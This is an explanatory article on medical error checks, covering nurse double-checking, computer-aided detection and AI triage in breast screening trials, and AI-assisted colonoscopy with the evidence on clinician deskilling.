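One incident can prove that an error can pass through every layer, and a careful reconstruction can show how. But a single case can't show how often this happens or how many other errors the same layers stopped, since books rarely describe overdoses that a scanner prevented. The reconstruction also depends on what participants remembered and were willing to say after they knew the outcome.

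Despite the case, Wachter says in PSNet's *New Insights Safety and Health IT* that he would not go to a hospital without barcoding. He ranks health IT among the top two or three causes of harm and also among the top two or three ways of catching errors. He thinks a study underestimated technology's role when it attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to it. If a doctor ignores a correct alert after 57 others that day, people may not count the resulting error as technological. They also wouldn't count the conversations that no longer happen. A nurse uneasy about an order could once tap the doctor on the shoulder, but now the doctor may be typing two floors away.

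Broader evidence supports keeping these systems. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration*, a systematic review, includes two Australian studies of electronic medication systems, each covering several hospitals. Both reported that nurses made fewer errors giving drugs with electronic systems than with paper, a modest but statistically significant difference. The kinds of error differed between electronic and paper systems, so a lower total doesn't mean that every kind became rarer.

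### When the second check is another nurse

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, notes that these checks can differ greatly. The second nurse may check the drug, the dose and the patient's details independently or, in a "primed" check, may confirm an answer the first nurse supplies, such as that the syringe holds 5 mg of morphine. Both can produce the same signature on the chart. The UCSF scanner acted much like a primed check, because it gave the nurse an answer when she needed someone to question it.

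*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* illustrates how a double check can fail. Observers watched staff treat simulated emergencies in children. In 29 cases, someone made an error while ordering or preparing a drug, and staff double-checked the drug before giving it. All 29 errors still reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step and passed it. In the other 15, the check apparently didn't cover that step. Emergencies leave little time for checking, so these results may be worse than those on an ordinary ward.

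Staff skip much of the procedure in calmer simulations too. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise in giving opioids safely, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double check. They checked the dose most often, but only 48% of the time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists the obstacles nurses face in practice: frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, no second nurse available, and a belief that the check isn't needed.

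Double checks are common, but there is surprisingly little evidence that they reduce errors. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, cite an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is a 29% drop, or one error prevented for about every 1,160 medications double-checked. They also note that a double check can diffuse responsibility, since each nurse may rely on the other to catch a mistake.

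A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues is the usual reference on the question, but later papers describe its conclusion differently. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions* cites it as finding that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* describes what appears to be the same review more cautiously, as finding insufficient evidence that double checks are associated with lower error rates than single checks. Most of the studies comparing the two had not defined independent checking or had not measured whether nurses did it. The cautious version fits that evidence better, because if most of the double checks were primed, the studies provide little evidence of what independent ones could achieve. *Analysis of omission* itself reports a 30% lower risk of omitted antibiotic doses with double checks.

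Double-checking only the most dangerous drugs would take less of nurses' time. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, those that double-checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 18.6) as those that checked every drug. The narrower rule may not be the cause, since units with no double check at all did not differ clearly from those that checked everything. Units may have introduced targeted checks in response to frequent errors, or those with targeted checks may be better at recording their mistakes.

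Even a properly independent double check may miss the same errors as the barcode scanner. Two nurses who separately compared the UCSF tablets with the order would both have counted 39 and approved them. To catch the error, at least one would have had to look up the boy's usual dose or calculate a safe one from his weight.

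## Breast screening from computer prompts to AI in place of a second radiologist

Breast screening programmes have long used a stricter version of the nurses' double check. Much of Europe uses double reading, in which two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray) and each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. European guidelines call for the two readings to be independent, as Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) explain in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. When the radiologists disagree, an arbitrator or a consensus conference settles the case.

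*Single Reading with Computer-Aided Detection for Screening Mammography*, an English trial from 2008, cites studies in which a second reader increased the number of cancers found by 4% to 14%. At the time, double reading was standard in at least 12 European countries but uncommon in the United States.

Even two readers who work separately miss many of the same cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 Danish mammograms and counts every cancer diagnosed within two years. The first reader alone missed 36.3% of the cancers, and double reading with arbitration missed 26.1%. Double reading therefore still missed about 72% of the cancers that the first reader missed. If the second reader had the same miss rate and made unrelated errors, that figure would be only 36%. Some of these cancers were probably invisible on the image or had not yet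 formed, and arbitration may have dismissed others that one reader had spotted.

The second reading also takes up a lot of radiologists' time. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, describes radiologists interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. It also reports that screening programmes are short of radiologists and that their workload is expected to grow as screening extends to more age groups. Software that could do some of this reading has been attractive for decades.

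### Prompts that were supposed to come second

The first such software was computer-aided detection, or CAD. It analyses a mammogram and places marks, called prompts, on areas that might be cancer. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998, Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of American mammograms.

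CAD was meant to catch what the radiologist had overlooked. It marked suspicious areas but did not assess whether they were cancer, and radiologists were supposed to study the films before looking at the prompts. If they had done exactly that, CAD would have been close to an independent check.

A British trial tested the CAD system R2 ImageChecker with 50 film readers, most of them radiologists. Each judged 180 cases with and without prompts, and on average the prompts made no significant difference. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) examined what readers did when the software missed a cancer. The trial contained only about 16 such cases, so Alberdi and colleagues assembled a new set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, 11 only in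 the wrong place and 9 not at all.

Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with prompts. They still had instructions to look at the films first, and nobody warned them that the software would do worse than before. They recalled only 52% of the cancers. Alberdi and colleagues couldn't tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cases were just difficult, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same films without prompts.

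| Cancers in the test | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers (30) | 52% | 68% |

Both explanations were partly right. Readers without CAD missed more than half of the unmarked cancers, so these were hard to detect, but readers with CAD missed nearly four-fifths. Experienced readers, when later told where the cancers were, thought some were invisible on the films. Excluding the six that were probably undetectable, the recall rates for unmarked cancers were still 33% with CAD and 54% without.

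Readers with CAD also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers (top row of the table), although correct marks should have helped them. That difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that these readers were more reluctant to recall anyone. They also recalled slightly fewer healthy women, and Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random. If the nine-point gap in the top row comes from differences between the readers and not from the prompts, missing prompts explain about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers, and misplaced prompts explain only about four of the 13 points on cancers marked in the wrong place.

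Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways in which a missing prompt could mislead readers. Some may have stopped searching too soon. Others may have noticed the abnormality but taken the lack of a mark as evidence that it was harmless, which would mean they used the software for interpretation, a task it was not designed for. Both habits are understandable, because a clean image was fairly good evidence that the woman was healthy, since an earlier evaluation found that the software marked about 90% of cancers. It also put an average of two marks on every case, so a mark was only weak evidence of cancer.

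Few readers seem to have noticed that the software had become worse. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found the prompts more useful than in the original trial because fewer were distracting.

Designing the software so that people must search before seeing its prompts may matter more than telling them to search first. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports an experiment in which some participants saw the prompts together with the mammogram, while others had to search and answer before the prompts appeared and could then change their answer. The second group missed fewer cancers overall, with no increase in false alarms. But they missed more of the cancers that the software had marked correctly (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because people dislike changing an answer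 they have already given.

### Whom the prompts helped and hindered

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the original British trial to see whether its average hid opposite effects. They rated each cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They measured each reader's skill as sensitivity (the share of cancers the reader recalls) plus specificity (the share of healthy women the reader does not recall) minus one. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

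Povyakalo and colleagues then estimated how prompts changed the chance of recalling a cancer, depending on the difficulty of the case and the skill of the reader. Among the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised sensitivity for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). Among the six most skilled readers, it lowered sensitivity for the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7). They concluded that the prompts had influenced readers, but that the gains and losses had cancelled out.

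The second figure is more alarming but less reliable. It is based on six readers and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the cutoffs after seeing the results. They also used the same unaided session to identify the best readers and to measure how far their performance dropped. People selected for an unusually good session tend to do worse in the next one, with or without software. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with their sensitivity, but the p-value was 0.08, which is only mild reassurance.

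Wrong suggestions attributed to modern AI can mislead experienced radiologists too. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) recounts that the researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

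Experience helped, but even experienced radiologists were unreliable when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare readings with right and wrong suggestions, but not with unaided readings, so the drop combines the benefit of a right suggestion with the harm of a wrong one. Unlike those for the prescribing students, these figures can't be used to work out how accurate the AI would have to be before radiologists did better with it than without it. A wrong BI-RADS rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer, since a radiologist can choose the wrong category and still recall the woman.

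### What CAD did in ordinary clinics

In American clinics, the most visible problem with CAD was false alarms. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. Specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so they recalled about 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this could have been chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after).

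NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that the marks were hard to use because radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every mark on a real cancer. As with prescribing alerts, so many false marks can lead people to dismiss the correct ones too, which means a tool that marks nearly every cancer can still add very little.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) was similarly discouraging, although it used later, digital images, by which time radiologists might have learned to use CAD better and the software might have improved. The study covered 271 radiologists at 66 facilities. According to the ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*, it compared 495,818 mammograms read with CAD and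 129,807 read without, and found no difference in sensitivity or specificity. Radiologists with CAD found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, but no more invasive cancers. Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015) describes CAD as an added cost without benefit to patients.

These American studies tested whether CAD helps a radiologist who would otherwise read alone. The 2008 English trial tested whether one reader with CAD could replace two readers, and its results were more favourable to CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* reports that the trial randomly assigned 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both ways. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198. The single reader recalled slightly more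 women, 3.9% compared with 3.4%. Each method also found some tumours that the other missed.

So the same kind of software looked nearly useless in one country and as good as a second radiologist in another. This may be partly because a second reader is a modest standard to match, since the first reader has already found most of what the second finds. English readers also recalled far fewer women than American readers did, so they may have been better at ignoring false marks.

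### The Swedish trial

The Swedish MASAI trial also replaced some human readings with software, but used the software's risk scores to decide which ones to replace. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. An AI system gave each mammogram in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains.

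*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. If the other 10% had two readers, radiologists would do 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a reduction of 45%. The trial's actual reduction was 44%.

The AI therefore replaced one of two human readings for most women, but a radiologist still read every mammogram. In The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, Jessie Gommers, first author on the final results, says the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

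But the trial removed an independent check. The remaining radiologist had the AI's output, so the person and the software did not search the image separately. A radiologist reading alone also knew that the AI had scored the image as lower risk and that no colleague would look at it. The CAD experiments suggest that radiologists would miss cancers under these conditions.

The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Some were visible on the mammogram and missed, so a programme that read mammograms less carefully would probably have more of them. Others grew after the screening. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

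| Result | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that AI-supported screening was non-inferior to double reading on interval cancers, meaning the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 20%, a limit they had set in advance. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

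The result is narrowly within the limit of 1.20 and does not prove that AI-supported screening leads to fewer interval cancers. Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", and the count was lower, but the difference could be due to chance. The interval cancers in the AI group also looked less dangerous. Fewer were invasive (75 compared with 89) and fewer were large (38 compared with 48), though Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive.

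### More cancers found, slightly fewer missed

The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it comes from the additional 1.4 cancers found at screening per 1,000 women. Interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and interval cancers. Using the rates in the table, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, in the AI group and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%, in the other group.

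Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed nearly eight per 1,000 women in the AI group and fewer than seven in the other. The other group presumably has undiagnosed cancers that account for the difference. Many of these will probably appear at later screenings, and the AI benefited women with similar cancers by bringing their diagnosis forward. Some might never cause harm, and detecting cancers like those also raises sensitivity but doesn't benefit the women.

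According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper by an expert panel, the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is a reasonable argument, although small invasive cancers can also be slow-growing. The argument is stronger because the AI did not improve sensitivity for in-situ cancers, some of which never become dangerous. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists in the AI group found 90.7% of in-situ cancers, compared with 91.8% in the other group. If AI-supported screening mainly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer cancers in the next screening round. The researchers plan to study this.

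### Why MASAI did better than CAD

The most obvious explanation is that AI is more accurate than the earlier computer prompts. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, describes an AI system that, working alone, outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists. It also cites a review in which AI was more accurate than radiologists in laboratory reading tests but about equal to them on consecutive images from real screening programmes. Even equal accuracy is a large improvement on the earlier prompts, which made 2,000 false marks for every true one.

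The score also makes the AI's output easier to use, because it separates women into groups whose risks differ enough for a radiologist to act on. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Suppose it did the same in Sweden, where double reading found five cancers per 1,000 women, and that a tenth of all women scored 10. About one in 23 of the women who scored 10 would have a cancer that double reading could find, compared with about one in 1,400 of the rest.

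Another possible explanation is that the AI directed human effort to the images that needed it. It didn't do this by adding readings, because women who scored 10 had two readings, like everyone in the comparison group. The difference was that their two radiologists had marks to examine and knew that the image belonged to a small group with many cancers, which may have led them to look longer or to recall women on weaker evidence. Alberdi and colleagues had already suspected that readers adjust to how many cancers they expect. Radiologists who read alone also had fewer images to get through.

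MASAI had no group in which the AI only sorted the images or only marked them, so its results cannot show how much each feature contributed.

The CAD experiments may also have exaggerated the danger by including too many software errors. Alberdi and colleagues chose cases so that the software failed on two-thirds of the cancers. On average, readers missed 61% of those 20 cancers with CAD and 43% without. If the software had failed on only one cancer in ten, the same increase in misses on those cancers would have raised the overall miss rate by less than two percentage points. An effect this small is hard to detect in a trial, and a modest benefit on other cases could hide it.

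Realistic error rates can explain why harm fades, but not why MASAI found 29% more cancers. The AI must have drawn attention to cancers that two radiologists would have missed, so the tool's accuracy and the way radiologists used it probably matter most.

The sorting also limits how much harm automation bias can do. If the lone readers trusted the AI completely and recalled nobody with a score below 10, they would miss the 13% of detectable cancers with low scores, or about 0.65 per 1,000 women. That would be a serious failure, but it is less than half of the 1.4 additional cancers per 1,000 that the AI group found. The trial's results already reflect any cancers the readers missed this way.

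### Cancers that radiologists and software both miss

A tool that finds the cancers radiologists already find can save work, but it can't do much to reduce missed cancers. The old CAD software had this weakness. Povyakalo and colleagues compared its performance with that of unaided readers on the same 60 cancers:

| | 45 easier cancers | 15 harder cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the 44 less skilled readers | 90% | 29% |
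| Found by the six most skilled readers | 92% | 40% |
| Correctly marked by CAD | 82% | 27% |

The less skilled readers missed about 25% of the cancers and the software missed 32%. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have missed the same 8%. Calculating the overlap separately for easier and harder cancers, as in the example of the 1,000 prescriptions, gives an estimate of about 14%. Shared difficulty therefore nearly doubles the number of cancers that neither would find, even if the software has no influence on the readers.

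Newer AI still does much worse on interval cancers, which screening misses, than on cancers found at screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested the version used in MASAI and a newer one. The MASAI version gave its highest score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening and 45.0% of interval cancers. For the newer version, the figures were 93.5% and 44.5%, so the update helped only with cancers that radiologists had found anyway.

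This fits the overlap in difficult lesions that Amoei and colleagues describe. But the comparison exaggerates the overlap, because interval cancers include tumours that grew after the mammogram, which no reader, human or machine, could have found. Even so, 45% is useful. If about a tenth of all mammograms score 10, the AI gives interval cancers that score more than four times as often as chance would. Two radiologists had presumably cleared many of these images, and in MASAI they would get a second look from readers who knew the score.

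The newer version's improvement may also matter because it moves more of the detectable cancers into the group that two radiologists read. Fewer cancers then depend on a single radiologist who has seen a low score, so the sorting is safer even though the AI finds no more of the cancers that people miss.

### Programmes that kept the AI separate

Sweden has also tested an arrangement closer to an independent check. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to the consensus conference even when neither radiologist had selected it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists plus the AI did better than two radiologists alone.

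*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, presents this trial's results alongside those of MASAI and AI-STREAM. AI-STREAM is a study of Korea's national programme, where one radiologist normally reads each image.

| Study | Arrangement | Compared with | Ratio of cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | AI sorts and marks images, one or two radiologists read them | Two radiologists | 1.29 |
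| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist and AI | Two radiologists | 1.04 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | AI alone | Two radiologists | 0.98 |
| AI-STREAM | One radiologist who sees the AI's marks | One radiologist | 1.14 |

MASAI has the highest ratio, but this doesn't show that radiologists do better when they see the AI's output, because the studies compared different things in programmes with different radiologists and recall practices. Given these differences, the review advises against using the average ratio of 1.13 that it calculates. No trial in the table randomly assigned radiologists to see the same AI's output before or after their own reading.

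The most striking result may be in the third row, where AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists (the confidence interval for the ratio was 0.93 to 1.04). If the AI can do that, a radiologist who relied on it completely would not greatly reduce the number of cancers found, but would not add to what the AI found either. The ratio counts only cancers found, so it does not show how many healthy women the AI would recall.

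Results from routine programmes are similar to MASAI's, although these studies did not randomly assign women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls stayed about the same. After the Danish programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. Better detection with fewer false positives is the opposite of what Fenton and colleagues found with CAD. Changes in the women screened or in the equipment could explain part of the improvement.

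None of these figures shows how carefully radiologists search an image that the AI has scored as low risk, or whether years of such work would weaken their own skill. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Allegretto that her team is now running the same AI on the mammograms from the comparison group. The researchers can then compare radiologists' performance on low-scoring images with and without the AI's output, which should show whether they missed more cancers when they knew the score was low. The team is also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original mammograms.

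## Colonoscopy and detection after the AI is switched off

The Swedish comparison may show how radiologists read with an AI score, but not how they would read if they later lost the AI. The most direct evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, where researchers have measured how well doctors find polyps without AI after working with it.

An endoscopist pushes the camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The software draws boxes around possible polyps on the live video, sometimes with a sound, and the endoscopist decides whether each is real and whether to remove it. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so if the endoscopist moves too fast or leaves a fold unexamined, both will miss any polyp left out of view.

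The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate*, in GI & Hepatology News, describes Dutch data in which the lower risk lasted beyond four years. But the rate ignores every adenoma after the first and depends heavily on who the patients are, so it doesn't measure the share of adenomas found.

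### How much AI helps while it is on

Inside Precision Medicine summarises a review of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 trials and estimates a relative increase of 26% for ENDO-AID, the system used at the Polish centres discussed below.

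The benefit in routine practice is probably smaller. The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) gave AI to 42 randomly selected facilities and compared them with 97 others. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those without it, a net gain of 4.9 percentage points.

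Some trials found no clear benefit from AI assistance. ReachMD reports one with 914 patients in German private practices, and GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* describes another in people with an inherited cancer risk. In *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, most of the additional adenomas detected with AI were tiny, and endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas with AI as without it.

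### The Polish study

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The centres were in a randomised trial of AI in screening, so the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers could therefore examine colonoscopies done without AI by doctors who used it on other days.

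The researchers compared unaided diagnostic colonoscopies in the three months before the AI arrived with those in the three months after, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre, when staff were still getting used to the system. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
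|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), about a fifth of its earlier level. After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

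The bottom row of the table shows that the endoscopists found adenomas less often with AI than they had before they ever used it, although that difference could be chance. If ENDO-AID had raised the original rate by its usual 26%, they would have found adenomas in about 36% of patients. Something seems to have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off.

### Whether the drop is lost skill

Deskilling could explain both declines if endoscopists had stopped searching carefully on every kind of day. Any change in the patients or the working day could also explain them, because nobody randomly assigned endoscopists to work with or without AI.

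Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Endoscopists may have hurried, and the additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent withdrawing the camera, the obvious way to check whether they hurried. They also didn't know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

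The recorded differences between patients in the two periods partly offset each other. The second period had a higher proportion of men, which should have raised detection. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it, since endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. The analysis adjusted for sex and whether a patient was over 60, but it couldn't correct for unrecorded differences. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest drops, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that these drops might be a return to normal after an unusually good three months.

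Budzyń and colleagues argue that time alone is an unlikely explanation, because such experienced endoscopists would not change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes deskilling less likely. The study included 734 examinations with AI, about 39 per endoscopist, and it would be surprising if these erased an ability built up over decades. A change of habit seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a tool become less motivated and less focused without it, which might reverse as quickly as it began.

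Replying to letters the journal published about the study, the researchers said their work was meant to generate hypotheses and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. Some press coverage was less cautious. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) writes that evidence suggests deskilling is starting to happen in medicine and other fields. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling in medicine in only one study, the Polish one.

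### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

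| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Detection barely changed in the experienced group (odds ratio for after compared with before 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The interval is compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. It also would not have detected any decline in finding polyps smaller than 5 mm. The AI did not help these endoscopists while it was on, so they may have paid little attention to it and had little chance to become dependent.

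Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results may differ because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss in detection may therefore fade once endoscopists no longer expect help.

Another study makes that explanation less convincing. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues studied a single centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms, so aided and unaided colonoscopies ran side by side for three years, much as in Poland. Unaided detection did not decline. Endoscopists who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed continued to improve in unaided colonoscopies, and the rest showed no significant change.

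However, ordinary learning over three years could have hidden some harm caused by the AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

### Inattention, lost skill and skill never gained

The Polish study is often cited as evidence that AI makes doctors worse in general, but AI might do so in three separate ways. Endoscopists might search less while the AI is on, lose skills they need when it is off, or never acquire those skills because they trained with it.

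The evidence that endoscopists search less with AI comes mainly from eye tracking. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the AI was on, and they mistook normal lining for polyps more often. Levartovsky and Kopylov think the endoscopists were looking for the boxes the software draws around suspected polyps instead of looking for polyps themselves. That would be most dangerous for polyps that the software tends to miss. The adenoma detection rate doesn't measure how often endoscopists miss these unmarked polyps, because the rate may rise even if they miss a few more, as long as they find many others.

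In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more favourably, as "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who no longer has to watch every frame so closely might concentrate on exposing the whole lining and deciding which growths matter. This is possible, but better exposure should also have helped on days without AI, and the Polish endoscopists did worse on those days.

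The Polish result suggests that clinicians lost skill, but the other two studies point against it. The drop in detection in the Polish study is large enough to take seriously, but the surge in patients can't be ruled out as a cause.

Trainees are the least studied group and perhaps the most vulnerable. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, a small group of trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of patients when using AI and 27.2% when working without it. A supervisor who saw only the aided results could easily overestimate a trainee's unaided skill. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* cites an editorial on the VA study, which similarly warned that AI could be a crutch that hides a lack of skill until the AI is removed.

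The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists did better with AI but did not clearly learn from it. Their detection rate was higher after the AI was removed than before it was introduced (36.3% compared with 31.9%), but three endoscopists who had started with the highest rates performed most of the final examinations. Adjusting for differences between endoscopists gave an odds ratio of 1.03, or almost no change. Everyone in the inexperienced group had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study, so the result is weak evidence about someone who has used AI since their first.

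### How often the AI would have to be missing

Suppose that detection rises by a gain *g* when the AI is available and falls by a loss *l* when it isn't, both compared with the rate before anyone used AI. If *u* is the share of colonoscopies without AI, the average change is:

change = (1 − u) × g − u × l

The gain and the loss cancel out when *u* equals g / (g + l). With the Polish loss of 6.0 points, the answer depends on which estimate of the gain is right:

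| Source of the gain | Gain in percentage points | Share without AI at which gain and loss cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Polish study | −3.1 | None, since detection is lower even with AI |
| Review of 44 trials | 8.0 | 57% |
| The same trials, if their unaided results were 6 points too low | 2.0 | 25% |
| VA study | 4.9 | 45% |

Taken at face value, the Polish figures mean that the centres would have been better off without AI even if it never failed. But if the surge in patients caused part of the decline, AI did less harm than the figures suggest, and it also had a benefit they don't show.

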